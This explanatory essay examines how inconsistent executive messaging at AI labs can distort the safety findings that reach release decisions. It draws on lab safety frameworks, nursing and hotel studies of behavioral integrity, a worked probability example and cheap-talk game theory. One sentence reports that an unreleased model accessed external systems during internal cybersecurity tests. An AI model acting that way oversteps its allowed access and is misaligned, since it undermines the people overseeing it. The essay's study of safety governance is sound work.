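# How inconsistent leadership distorts the information behind safety decisions in AI labs

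## What inconsistent leadership is and how it can distort safety information

Companies that build advanced AI systems have to decide before each release whether a model is safe enough for the public. The people who decide rarely test the model themselves, so they rely on what staff tell managers and what managers pass on. Leaders can distort this information by telling different people incompatible things, or by saying one thing and doing another. Mira Murati, former chief technology officer of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, complained of such conduct in recorded testimony played during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The Standard reported that she was concerned about chief executive Sam Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", although she also testified that she had wanted him to stay in the job.

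A complaint that a leader is inconsistent, which most people would see as a matter of character or office politics, bears on safety only if the inconsistency changes what information reaches the people who decide. That claim needs its own evidence, because a leader can be maddening to work for and still hear every piece of bad news in time.

### How a safety finding reaches a release decision

Suppose a researcher at an AI lab is testing the safeguards on a new model and finds that it will help with a dangerous biology task if the user spreads the request over several conversations. This works in three of twenty attempts. At this point, nobody above her knows about the problem. She knows it in detail, including the wording that worked, the attempts that failed, and the variants she had no time to try.

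Her team lead needs to find out whether a colleague can repeat the result and whether any other team's tests bear on it. After that the finding enters a formal procedure. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, staff compile two documents. A Capabilities Report gives the results of tests for dangerous abilities, along with any observations that should affect how a reader interprets them. A Safeguards Report sets out how severe harm could come about in the planned release, how well the protections work, how much risk remains, and any notable limitations of the information. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel drawn from several parts of the company, which can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the protections inadequate and propose others. (In 2023 a different internal group, the deployment safety board or DSB, reviewed OpenAI's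 models before release.)

The panel only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk, and can do so without the panel's participation. Company leaders also appoint the panel's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Executives therefore need the panel's reasons, an honest estimate of the remaining risk, and any dissent, as well as its recommendation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, adds a written justification for accepting the risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

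The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives and, according to OpenAI (2025), can delay a major release until the company resolves safety concerns. The board can also reverse a decision. To use these powers well, directors have to know what the executives knew and left out, and who objected. But the reports that the committee can require come from OpenAI's leadership, whose decisions it reviews.

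Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes Risk Reports under the 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, with sensitive details redacted. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, must approve a report in only one case, when the decision to go ahead rests partly on how little risk the model adds to what already exists. Since April 2026 Anthropic has also had to brief the Trust regularly, and the Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report.

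Both companies have also created alternative channels for safety information. Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected breach of the framework and can ask for a summary of the test results and the panel's recommendation, with highly sensitive material removed. The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let staff anonymously notify a Responsible Scaling Officer of possible breaches.

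This procedure still leaves much to individual judgment, because no rule can settle in advance which limitations are notable. The researcher's three successes in twenty go into the Safeguards Report if she and her lead decide they belong there, and they reach the board if several more people agree.

The path that safety information takes also keeps changing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that on 1 September the company still classified its new Astra model under the Preparedness Framework. Accounts differ on who sees all the risks together. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI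 had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided up its work. OpenAI replied that the team still exists, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody disputes that different senior people are responsible for different risks, so it matters a good deal whether leadership tells them all the same thing.

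### The vocabulary

Inconsistent messages are incompatible statements that a leader makes to different people or groups about the same matter. The definition applies regardless of motive, so it covers lying, forgetting, and agreeing with whoever is in the room.

A related failing is a gap between a leader's words and conduct. *Behavioral Integrity* (Simons, 2002) gives that name to the match others perceive between a manager's words and deeds, including whether the manager keeps promises and lives by the values he or she professes. Because this is a perception, two employees can honestly rate the same manager differently.

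Employee voice means voluntarily raising a concern, error or idea with someone who could act on it. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) calls this upward voice when the listener holds a higher position. Silence means withholding a concern or information that others could use. An engineer who never noticed a flaw is therefore not silent in this sense, though to the board that engineer looks the same as one who noticed it and said nothing.

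Whether people in an organization raise concerns depends partly on the speaking-up climate, which is their shared expectation of what happens to those who speak up and whether it does any good. Morrison, Wheeler-Smith and Kamdar studied 42 groups of engineers at a chemical company in *Speaking Up in Groups*, and divide the idea into a belief about safety and a belief about efficacy. When people share the belief that speaking up is both dangerous and futile, researchers call this a climate of silence. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that nobody will suffer for admitting errors or raising concerns. It covers more kinds of risky candour but not whether candour has any effect, so a team can feel safe and still keep quiet because its earlier warnings changed nothing.

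Upward distortion is the loss, delay or softening of information as it passes from subordinates to superiors. A back channel is an informal route that bypasses the normal line of reporting, such as a private call from an engineer to a director.

### Conduct that only resembles inconsistency

Leaders can have good reasons for contradicting themselves. Suppose a chief executive promises the safety team two months of testing, then changes her mind and cuts it to three weeks. If she tells everyone concerned and explains why, they all then work from the same facts, and nobody has received an inconsistent message. Breaking the promise may still damage her behavioral integrity. The problem is more serious if she tells the product team about the three weeks but lets the safety team keep planning for two months.

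Confidentiality is another innocent explanation. Executives know about security breaches, negotiations and personnel matters that they cannot discuss, and labs limit or redact sensitive safety material under their own policies. An executive can truthfully say "I can't talk about that", but "Nothing is going on" may be false. A fair test is whether a listener who later learned the rest would find the earlier statement false or only incomplete, though a carefully chosen omission can mislead as much as a lie.

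Managers also disagree honestly. If the head of research tells staff that a model is not ready and the head of product tells them that it is, staff hear conflicting claims, but each manager holds to one view. Staff can see where the managers disagree and ask someone with the authority to settle it. The disagreement becomes inconsistent leadership if that person privately tells each manager that he or she has won.

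Staff find these situations hard to tell apart. An employee who missed the announcement sees only a broken promise. Staff act on what they believe about a leader, so a mistaken belief that the leader is two-faced can damage the flow of information as much as a correct one. Because such beliefs can be mistaken, staff testimony about a leader's inconsistency is good evidence of what they believed but weaker evidence of what the leader did.

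### Five ways the information can go wrong

A leader's inconsistency could lead to a bad release decision through five mechanisms. Each is a hypothesis, and any of them can operate without the others.

When leaders are inconsistent, staff may stop trusting them and keep quiet. Suppose an executive has told the safety team that test results will set the release date. A researcher with a bad result then learns from a friend in sales that the executive has promised a customer the model by the first of the month. Reporting her finding would mean an awkward meeting and perhaps a reputation for being difficult. She would accept that if she believed bad results could move the date, but now she has less reason to believe it, or to believe the executive's assurance that bad news will never count against her. Reporting now seems both riskier and more pointless. The pointlessness may matter more, since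 SIOP, the professional society of industrial and organizational psychologists, points to some evidence that apathy is a more common reason for silence than fear. Her doubt can then spread to colleagues. Morrison and colleagues argue that a group's climate grows out of everyday talk and memorable incidents, such as a colleague being reprimanded for speaking up. Research supports the link between inconsistency and distrust. *How Leader Alignment of Words and Deeds Affects Followers* (2015), a meta-analysis, found that trust was more strongly linked to a leader's behavioral integrity than to their moral integrity. Whether distrust then led someone to withhold a safety finding has to be established case by case.

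Other employees keep reporting, but report what they think the leader wants. An executive who praises caution in front of the whole company and asks in private why testing takes so long has given staff two statements of his preferences, and many will take the private one as real. Without anyone lying, the researcher writes that the safeguard failed in three of twenty attempts, her lead writes that bypasses were uncommon, and whoever briefs the executives writes that the safeguards performed well with minor exceptions. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple version of this behavior in a laboratory game where one player could choose whether to disclose private information to another. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, and how much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected the receiver to do.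 A leader who openly and consistently wants good news will also get softened reports, but everyone softens them in the same direction, so a sensible reader can allow for it. With an inconsistent leader, staff make different guesses about what he wants, and the reader cannot tell which reports to discount.

A third possibility is that groups that have been told different things work from different premises and cannot combine what they know, even when nobody is afraid or softens a report. Suppose the executive tells the safety team that the model will go to two hundred selected testers, and tells the product team to prepare for a general launch. The safety team judges the remaining risk acceptable, which it may well be for two hundred known people. The product team reports that safety has signed off. Both reports are accurate on their own terms, but anyone who reads them together would wrongly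 conclude that the safety team has approved a general launch. This could do particular harm at OpenAI, because a Safeguards Report assesses the risk of a given deployment, and a panel that has the wrong deployment in mind will review the wrong risk. Only comparing notes would prevent this, because even people who feel free to speak up don't know that anything is wrong.

People who cannot rely on what a leader tells them start to check it. They ask colleagues what the leader told them, save messages, insist on getting things in writing, and sound out a director over dinner. This leaves them less time for testing models. Mayer and Gavin (2005), in *Trust in management and performance*, found that employees' trust in their plant managers and top management correlated with their ability to keep their attention on productive work, though well-run plants might produce both. Back channels sometimes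 carry a warning that was lost on the official route. But they leave no record, reach only the people the sender happens to know, and can make one rumour that arrives by two routes look like two independent reports. The sender may also think the problem is being dealt with.

In the last mechanism, the board mistakes silence for good news. Directors meet few engineers, and when they hear no objection they are apt to conclude that nobody objects. That conclusion is sound only if someone with an objection would probably have raised it. Similarly, in the experiment by Jin and colleagues, many receivers were not skeptical enough about information the sender had withheld unless they got repeated feedback. Boards get little such feedback because major releases are few and most flaws are not obvious. An inconsistent leader can make the error worse by assuring directors that staff speak freely while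 giving staff reason not to.

### What silence is worth to a board

A simple calculation shows how badly a board can misjudge a model's safety. Suppose that one model in ten has a serious flaw and that three engineers work closely enough with the model to find it. If the flaw exists, each engineer notices and reports it with probability *s*, independently of the others. Suppose also that nobody raises a false alarm and that the board receives no reports.

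Picture 10,000 such models, 1,000 with the flaw and 9,000 without. The sound models all produce silence. If *s* is 0.8, each engineer fails to report a real flaw one time in five, so all three fail in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 of the flawed cases, which is eight models. Silence then accompanies 9,008 models, of which eight have the flaw: about 0.09%. If *s* is 0.2, all three fail in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 of the flawed cases. Silence accompanies 9,512 models, 512 of them flawed, or 5.4%. For any *s*:

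P(flaw, given silence) = 0.1(1 − *s*)³ ÷ [0.1(1 − *s*)³ + 0.9]

If a board assumes its staff are candid when they are reticent, it understates the risk about sixtyfold. It thinks it is accepting a 1 in 1,100 chance when the chance is 1 in 19. The starting figure of 10% is invented, but the size of the error hardly depends on it. With a starting figure of 1%, the board would understate the risk by a factor of about 64.

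The probability *s* combines the chance that an engineer notices the flaw with the chance that they report it once they have noticed, and leadership mostly affects the second. If each engineer has a 90% chance of noticing the flaw, *s* drops from 0.8 to 0.2 when the chance of reporting it drops from about 89% to about 22%. Allowing for false alarms changes the two results little. They would be 0.10% and 6.2% if each engineer wrongly raised the alarm over 5% of sound models.

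The result depends most on the assumption that engineers report independently, which is also the least plausible assumption. Three engineers who sat in the same meeting and heard an executive dismiss the same warning will tend to keep quiet together. In the extreme case, they all speak or all stay silent, so silence from three engineers is no more informative than silence from one. A much milder dependence is nearly as bad. Suppose that, when a flaw exists, there is a one-in-ten chance that something silences all three at once, while each engineer's overall chance of reporting stays at 0.8. The risk after silence is then about 1.1%, twelve times the figure under independence, and adding a hundred more engineers exposed to the same influence would barely lower it.

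| Each engineer's chance of reporting a real flaw | How the three behave | Chance of a flaw after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Independently | 0.09% |
| 0.8 | One-in-ten chance of a shared silence | 1.1% |
| 0.8 | All speak or all stay silent | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | Independently | 5.4% |
| 0.2 | All speak or all stay silent | 8.2% |

The chance that each person reports a problem, *s*, can also fall as more people know about it. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) argue in *The voice bystander effect* that employees feel less need to raise a problem when their colleagues also know about it, so managers can remain unaware of something everyone on the front line understands. Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019) reports that the effect appeared in a survey of 132 employees and their managers and in two experiments, and that it held after the researchers controlled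 for whether people felt safe and thought that speaking would help. In the worked example, one engineer with a 0.8 chance of reporting gives the board more assurance than three who each have less than about a 0.42 chance. When a director takes comfort from the number of people who could have objected, that number may have made an objection less likely.

### Evidence that would show each mechanism at work

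Attributing a bad decision to inconsistent leadership requires dated evidence of four things: the leader made incompatible statements or acted against their word, staff knew it, someone below the leader held relevant information, and that information arrived late, altered or not at all. Records tend to preserve the beginning and end of this sequence but not the middle, so an inquiry may find an unsent warning and a disastrous decision without learning why the warning's author never sent it. If staff were already silent before the contradictions began, the contradictions cannot have caused them to fall silent. Staff need not have known of the contradiction in cases of split premises, where their ignorance of it is part of the evidence.

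The depth of a record says little about how bad an organization is. Lawsuits and public inquiries open files that other organizations keep shut.

| Mechanism | Evidence for it | What else could explain the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lost trust, then silence | People who held the finding wrote or testified that they kept it back because they doubted the leader's word; reporting fell once the contradiction became known | A consistently harsh boss; overwork; nobody noticed the flaw |
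| Reports fitted to the leader's wishes | Successive drafts in which figures and caveats drop out on the way up; different versions for audiences with different apparent tastes | Ordinary summarizing; a leader with a steady, well-known liking for good news |
| Split premises | Documents from the same weeks in which teams assume different users, dates or approvals, each traceable to the same leader | Poor record-keeping; an announced change that reached one team late |
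| Checking and back channels | Saved messages, side memos, private approaches to directors, colleagues comparing what the leader told each of them | Normal informal contact; a personal feud; a formal route too slow for an urgent matter |
| Silence taken as good news | Minutes or testimony in which directors cite the absence of complaints as grounds for confidence, while staff held concerns at the time | Directors knew of the concerns and accepted the risk; they asked staff directly and got a false answer |

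## Research on whether leaders' words match their deeds

Most of the research on inconsistent leaders comes from hotels and hospitals. Researchers ask employees how well a manager's words match their deeds, then compare the answers with measures such as trust in the manager, hotel profits, or the number of errors nurses report. The nursing studies are the most relevant to AI safety, because a head nurse who never hears about a treatment error is in much the same position as an executive who never hears about a failed safeguard.

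### How researchers measure behavioral integrity

Simons introduced behavioral integrity in 2002 to describe how well managers' words match their conduct, whether or not their values are moral. A manager who says that speed matters more than caution, and runs the team that way, has high behavioral integrity. If a manager never professes any values, employees have no words to compare with the manager's conduct, however admirable it is. Lapses of every size count, from starting meetings late to breaking a promise about someone's job.

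A common questionnaire asks employees how far they agree with six statements about their manager. The *Supervisor Behavioral Integrity for Safety Scale*, a version for dangerous workplaces, runs from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). A typical item for nurses is "My head nurse always practices the safety protocols he/she preaches." The average of the answers is the manager's score. Halbesleben, Leroy and colleagues, in *Living Up to Safety Values in Health Care* (2013), use the safety version only for leaders who profess high standards, because a supervisor who openly disregarded safety and acted accordingly would otherwise score well.

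The safety scale has a reliability of .87, which means that people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. That is a good sign for the questionnaire, but a person's six answers can be consistent and still be wrong about the manager.

A manager's integrity score also depends on which employees give the rating. Hotel Executive's *Cornell Study Underscores Importance of Manager Integrity* describes a survey of more than 1,900 employees at 107 hotels, in which Black employees were especially sensitive to managers' failures of integrity. The finding doesn't establish whether those employees were more likely to notice such failures or encountered more of them.

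### Profit, trust and performance

Simons (2012) describes a survey of 6,800 employees at 76 franchised Holiday Inn hotels. Hotels whose managers scored higher for integrity made more profit. Bakadesuyo's *What is trust worth to a company?* quotes his estimate that a hotel scoring an eighth of a point higher on the five-point scale could expect extra profit worth 2.5% of its revenue, or more than $250,000 a year. An eighth of a point is a bigger difference than it looks, because each hotel's score averages the views of roughly ninety people, and averages vary much less than individual opinions. Simons, McLean Parks and Tomlinson (2018), in *The benefits of walking your talk*, report that 13% of the variation in profitability was associated with managers' integrity. Part of the link ran through employees' trust, commitment, and willingness to do more for guests than the job required.

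Profit comes from the accounts, so employees who like their manager cannot inflate it by giving higher survey ratings. But profit could still affect whether managers keep their word, rather than the reverse. A manager whose hotel is losing money may have to break promises about raises and staffing that a manager with a full hotel can keep.

In *How Leader Alignment of Words and Deeds Affects Followers* (2015), Simons, Leroy, Collewaert and Masschelein pooled 21 usable studies, seven of them unpublished, covering 35 separate samples. They compared the results with earlier meta-analyses of two related ideas, moral integrity and breach of the psychological contract. Moral integrity is consistent adherence to values that the observer finds acceptable. A breach of the psychological contract is an employer's failure, in the employee's eyes, to honor the terms of their exchange, spoken or unspoken.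 The figures below are correlations, corrected for the imprecision of questionnaires and shown without their signs; 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Outcome among employees | Behavioral integrity | Moral integrity | Broken psychological contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the leader | .78 | .67 | .65 (with mistrust) |
| Commitment to the organization | .56 | No comparable figure | .38 |
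| Performance of assigned work | .27 | .13 (inferred) | .24 |
| Citizenship: helpful work beyond assigned duties | .26 | .13 (inferred) | .14 |

Behavioral integrity had a significantly stronger link with trust than moral integrity did, and significantly stronger links with commitment and citizenship than broken contracts did. The four researchers had expected moral failings and broken contracts to damage trust and commitment more, since both seemed likelier to provoke strong feelings, but they found no sign of this. The differences between behavioral integrity and broken contracts in their links with trust and assigned work could be due to chance. The comparison with moral integrity on performance is rougher, because the researchers had to work out those figures from another team's statistical model.

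One explanation they offer is that judging whether someone keeps their word is already very close to judging whether to trust them. This overlap also makes the .78 figure somewhat less impressive, because an employee who has just agreed that her manager keeps promises has already partly answered the question about trust.

Behavioral integrity has a far weaker link with how well employees do their assigned work. The correlation is .27, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation in performance, and the researchers estimate that the true correlation ranges from almost nothing in some settings to .53 in others. In their model, behavioral integrity is linked to trust (.72), trust to commitment (.55) and commitment to performance (.23). Multiplying these gives an indirect link of about .09, compared with a direct link of .27 that bypasses trust and commitment. Simons attributes the direct link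 to clarity, because employees spend less effort guessing what a leader wants when the leader's actions match the leader's words. If he is right, inconsistency would do harm even among employees who don't resent the leader, much as it would if staff fitted their reports to a guess about what an executive wants to hear. But the pooled studies did not measure clarity, and anything else the model leaves out could produce the same direct link.

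None of the four outcomes is whether employees told the leader about a problem. For that, the best evidence comes from nurses.

### Head nurses and reported errors

In *Behavioral integrity for safety, priority of safety, psychological safety, and patient safety*, Leroy, Dierynck and colleagues (2012) tested whether head nurses who follow their own safety rules can ease what they call a double bind. A head nurse has to enforce safety protocols, but she also needs nurses to tell her when they break one. Responding harshly to every breach gives nurses good reason to hide them, while responding to every admission with sympathy may lead nurses to conclude that the protocols are optional.

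Researchers surveyed 54 nursing teams in four Belgian hospitals, according to Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk the Safety Talk* (2012). Each team had a head nurse and at least three nurses under her. The nurses filled in paper forms and left them in a sealed box or envelope. They rated the head nurse's integrity on safety, how high a priority the team gave to safety, and the team's psychological safety, for instance by saying whether colleagues hold mistakes against people. Six months later, the researchers looked at treatment errors that nurses had reported to the head nurse.

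Teams whose head nurse scored higher on integrity gave safety a higher priority, and their members felt safer admitting mistakes. Teams with more of this psychological safety reported more errors, while teams that gave safety a higher priority reported fewer. Both factors helped explain how the head nurse's integrity was related to the number of reports, but because they were related to reporting in opposite ways, a more consistent head nurse could end up with more reports or fewer.

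The opposite signs make sense because the number of reported errors is the number of errors nurses make multiplied by the share they report. Suppose better habits cut a ward's errors from 20 a month to 12. If the nurses report 90% of their errors, the head nurse sees the number fall from 18 to about 11. If they report 30%, she sees it fall from 6 to about 4. The improvement is the same, but it is much easier to see when nurses report most of their errors. Leroy and colleagues found a pattern of this kind, with a stronger link between safety priority and reported errors in teams with more psychological safety.

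The same arithmetic can mislead more senior leaders, a problem that also appears in Amy Edmondson's research on error reporting. In the example, the candid ward has improved but still reports 11 errors, while the silent ward has not improved and reports 6. A hospital director who ranked wards by reported errors would mistakenly praise the silent ward's head nurse. An AI executive who compared teams by the number of safety problems they raised could make the same mistake.

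Infection Control Today presented the study as showing that nurses made fewer errors with patients. The researchers counted only errors that nurses reported, so they could not tell whether patients came to less harm. Fifty-four teams is also a small sample for an analysis with this many linked parts. Still, the study supports a point that matters for AI labs, which is that leaders who follow the rules can enforce them without making people afraid to admit breaking one.

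Halbesleben and colleagues suggest three ways this might work. People find it easier to be candid with a consistent supervisor because they can predict the reaction. Consistency also makes clear which conduct is forbidden, so nurses know what they can safely discuss. And it suggests that the supervisor cares about safety for its own sake, so reporting a problem seems helpful.

### Injuries that nurses kept to themselves

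The same group got around the counting problem by studying injuries to the nurses themselves. In three anonymous online surveys, six months apart, 658 nurses at four hospitals in the American Midwest listed their recent injuries, such as needlesticks and chemical splashes. For each injury, they said how many workdays they had missed and whether they had told the hospital. The researchers divided the injuries each nurse had reported to the hospital by all the injuries she listed to find the share that management hears about, which an ordinary incident log cannot show. The average share was 69% in the first survey, 60% in the second and 71% in the third.

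Nurses who gave their head nurse higher ratings for integrity on safety later felt safer speaking to her and took fewer shortcuts around safety procedures. Nurses who felt safer and took fewer shortcuts then had fewer and less severe injuries, and reported a larger share of them to the hospital. This is about as close as the research comes to showing that a leader's consistency affects what the organization knows.

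The link with reporting is weak, though. Over the full year, the correlation between a head nurse's integrity in the first survey and the share of injuries reported in the third was .09, or less than 1% of the variation. The correlation for psychological safety in the first survey was .23. A nurse's decision to report seems to depend more directly on what she expects to happen if she speaks up than on her opinion of the head nurse's consistency. That consistency is probably one of several things that shape her expectation.

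Measuring the supposed cause before the supposed effect helps, but it does not settle which came first. A nurse who gets hurt may think less of her head nurse afterwards. The researchers tested this reverse explanation and rejected it because it fitted the data badly, but the published figures are puzzling. The reverse model adds eight links to a simpler one, yet its measure of misfit is larger, at 263 against 152 in the analysis of how often injuries happened. Extra links give a model more freedom to match the data and should not normally make the fit worse. The test is therefore weak evidence against reverse causation.

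The researchers also could not record which of the roughly 50 head nurses supervised each of these 658 nurses, because the hospitals were concerned about confidentiality. Different nurses' ratings of the same head nurse are not independent, so the results are probably less certain than the published significance levels imply.

### Newer tests

Experiments can test cause and effect more cleanly. *Leader and Organizational Behavioral Integrity and Follower Behavioral Outcomes* (Ete, Epitropaki and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 211 and 200 participants. In the first, working adults in Britain read about an imaginary leader or organization. Those who read about a leader were randomly assigned a high-integrity, low-integrity or neutral description, with 34 to 37 people in each group. A third study gathered matched answers from 280 employees of a British fire and rescue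 service and their co-workers. The results partly supported the idea that people identify with leaders and organizations that keep their word, and then behave better themselves.

Because participants were randomly assigned, any differences in their responses were caused by the written scenario. But telling a real boss that a launch should be delayed may carry serious risks that thinking badly of an invented one does not. The outcomes were also limited to identification, the followers' own integrity and helpful behavior, and did not include reporting a hazard.

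In *Role of Supervisor Behavioral Integrity for Safety*, Peker, Doğru and Meşe (2022) studied 389 blue-collar workers. Workers who thought top management took safety seriously behaved more safely, partly because they were more motivated to. The researchers also examined whether a supervisor's consistency changes that relationship. This question is useful for AI labs because a chief executive's policy reaches researchers through their team leads.

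In *Antecedents of Workplace Psychological Safety in Public Safety and Frontline Healthcare*, Ip, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on these dangerous jobs from 2010 to January 2025 and found 16 studies that met their criteria. Eleven surveyed people at a single point in time, three followed them over time and two were field experiments. Leaders' integrity was associated with higher psychological safety, but the reviewers warn that the study designs limit any conclusion about cause.

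Two papers from 2026 cover related leadership styles but do not test whether leaders' words match their deeds. *Nurses' Silence Behavior as a Mediator* covers authentic leadership and nurses' intention to report near misses. *Transformational Leadership and the Reporting of Patient Safety Events Among Emergency Nurses* covers leaders who inspire their staff. A leader could be inspiring and still break promises, so results about these styles cannot be treated as results about behavioral integrity.

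### Reasons for doubt

Nearly all of this research measures what employees think of a leader. No one checked whether the head nurses kept their promises, for example. A low score may therefore help predict that employees will stay silent, but it is weak evidence that the leader misled anyone.

In many studies the same person rates both the leader and the outcome. Someone who likes her manager may give generous answers to every question, including questions about her own commitment. If liking were the only thing connecting two sets of answers, the correlation between them would equal liking's correlation with the first multiplied by its correlation with the second. Liking would need a correlation of only about .52 with each set to produce the meta-analysis's .27 for performance, but about .88 with each to produce the .78 for trust, a high figure for general goodwill. So liking alone probably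 does not explain the result for trust, though it could explain a good part of it, and it could more easily explain the weaker results.

Some studies have partial defenses. The hotel researchers used financial records. Halbesleben and colleagues measured head nurses' general integrity separately from their integrity about safety, and found that controlling for general integrity did not meaningfully improve their models. They also compared nurses' answers with hospital records. At one hospital, nurses described an average of 1.98 injuries each, while the hospital's own figure was 1.33. The gap is consistent with some injuries going unreported, but the surveys were anonymous, so the researchers could not check any individual's answers.

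The evidence makes it quite likely that employees trust consistent leaders more, but only plausible that consistency leads people to report more of what goes wrong.

### When different groups hear different things

Questionnaires about whether leaders' words match their deeds can entirely miss a different failing, telling two groups incompatible things. Suppose an executive promises the safety team that the launch will wait for its results and promises the sales team that the launch date is fixed. Until that date, both teams may believe that the executive keeps promises and would say so on a questionnaire. If the results come in early and look good, the executive keeps both promises, and nobody learns that they could have conflicted.

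Averaging employees' ratings of a leader makes inconsistent messages even harder to detect. The average is 3 out of 5 whether ten employees all give the leader a 3 or five give a 5 and five give a 1, although the second pattern is what one might expect if the leader has favored one group at the other's expense. To detect inconsistent messages, a researcher would have to compare groups and ask what the leader told each of them about the same matter.

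The findings apply best to the period after staff discover the contradiction. A contradictory message then looks much like a broken promise, so trust is likely to fall. The findings offer little evidence about the time before discovery, when two teams may be working in good faith from different premises. High trust could even be harmful then, because people who trust a leader have less reason to check what the leader told others.

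Employees' distance from a leader also matters. The research mostly concerns direct supervisors, whom employees see every day. A researcher at an AI lab may see the chief executive only at company meetings, and much of what she believes about him will come from colleagues. The problems she might report are also less clear-cut than a needlestick injury, so she has an easy excuse to say nothing.

### The case for some inconsistency

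Several scholars argue that leaders should not remove every inconsistency between their statements, or between their statements and their conduct. In *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984), the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg objected to the assumption that clearer communication is always better. People with different views can all support a loosely worded goal because each can interpret it in their own way. Loose wording also makes it possible to change course later without a public reversal. Eisenberg saw that ambiguity could also protect the powerful, since a leader who was never specific can deny having meant any particular thing.

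At an AI lab, a chief executive might announce that the company will release a model only when it is safe. Researchers and salespeople can all agree with that, and forcing them to define "safe" a year in advance could start a fight over a model that does not exist yet. But the vagueness does more harm as the release approaches, because once teams have to plan it, the freedom of interpretation that Eisenberg valued can leave them working from different premises.

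In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), the Swedish organization theorist Nils Brunsson argued that organizations often depend on people whose demands conflict. An organization can survive by answering some demands with talk, others with formal decisions and others with action. An AI company with impatient investors and worried regulators is an obvious candidate for this behavior. This explains why decent people may run an organization that contradicts itself, and why replacing them may not help. A board cannot oversee a company if it is one of the groups the company answers with talk.

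In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen defend the practice of announcing corporate social responsibility (CSR) ideals that a company does not yet meet. Employees and critics can hold the company to these ideals, which may improve its conduct. A lab's commitment to two months of testing could work in this way if it gave a researcher something to cite when her manager offered three weeks. For this to work, it seems that she must be able to cite the commitment without suffering for it, and that the lab must present it as a goal, since a statement that the lab already tests for two months would be false if it tests for three weeks.

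Research on behavioral integrity partly accounts for these pressures. Middle managers often have to promote company values they do not share, according to the meta-analysis. Halbesleben and colleagues add that a leader may have to profess high safety standards without the means to act on them. A team lead who promises thorough testing and then loses half her computing budget will look inconsistent to her team, though her superiors caused the inconsistency.

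All three defenses apply best to goals and values. They are much weaker for facts that people must act on soon, such as the release date, the intended users and whether the safety panel has approved the model.

### Public promises and private ones

Making leaders address everyone at once might stop them from telling each group what it wants to hear. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked out when this would succeed. Cheap talk is the economists' term for statements that take no money or effort to make, bind nobody and cannot be verified. In their model, one person knows a fact and talks to two listeners, who each then choose an action. The listeners do not know the fact, but they know what the speaker stands to gain.

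Suppose an executive knows whether a release date is firm or can move. If it is firm, the safety team should run its most urgent tests first. If it can move, the team should start a longer program. The sales team should promise customers the date only if it is firm. Each team wants its plans to fit the truth, but the executive has other interests and might like the safety team to relax and the sales team to sell.

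For each team, write down how much better off the executive is when the team acts on the truth than when it acts on the opposite. Call this *v* for the safety team and *w* for the sales team. Both can differ according to whether the date is firm or movable, and a negative number means that the executive would gain by misleading the team. The safety team can believe a private statement only if *v* is at least zero in both situations. If it were negative in one of them, the executive would lie in that situation, and the team could no longer tell a true statement from a false one. The same goes for the sales team and *w*. A public statement reaches both teams, so the executive has to weigh the two effects together. The teams can believe it if:

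*v*(firm) + *w*(firm) ≥ 0 and *v*(movable) + *w*(movable) ≥ 0

The numbers in this table are invented to show three possible results.

| Situation | *v*: firm, movable | *w*: firm, movable | Sum: firm, movable | Who can believe a private statement | Who can believe a public statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite temptations | −1, 3 | 3, −1 | 2, 2 | Neither team | Both teams |
| Strong temptation to mislead sales | 1, 1 | 3, −3 | 4, −2 | Safety team only | Neither team |
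| Same temptation, more at stake with the safety team | 4, 4 | 3, −3 | 7, 1 | Safety team only | Both teams |

When the executive's temptations are opposite, they always want the safety team to think that the date can move and the sales team to think that it is firm. Neither team can learn anything about the date from what the executive says in private. When both teams are listening, however, the executive does better by telling the truth. If the date is firm, claiming that it can move gains 1 from the safety team and loses 3 from the sales team. If the date can move, claiming that it is firm gains 1 from the sales team and loses 3 from the safety team. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, and give the example of a politician who courts liberal and conservative voters and is more credible when both groups are present.

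Publicity can also destroy honest communication. In the table's second row, the executive has no reason to mislead the safety team and could answer it honestly in private, but badly wants the sales team to promise the date even when it may slip. Both teams know that the executive would therefore call even a movable date firm in a joint meeting, so the safety team learns nothing from the claim. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. They suggest that letters of recommendation are private for a similar reason, since a referee may be less honest if the candidate will read the letter. Journalists and investors are a similar extra audience when they are likely to hear what was said at a company meeting. Staff may then have good reason to discount what an executive says there and to ask again in a smaller meeting.

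In the last row, the executive is as tempted to mislead sales as before, and the only change is that a well-informed safety team is worth more to the executive. A public statement works again because misleading sales would also mean misleading safety, and the executive would lose too much by doing that. The most useful lesson for anyone designing rules for a lab may be that publicity helps when the speaker would lose something substantial by misleading at least one of the listeners.

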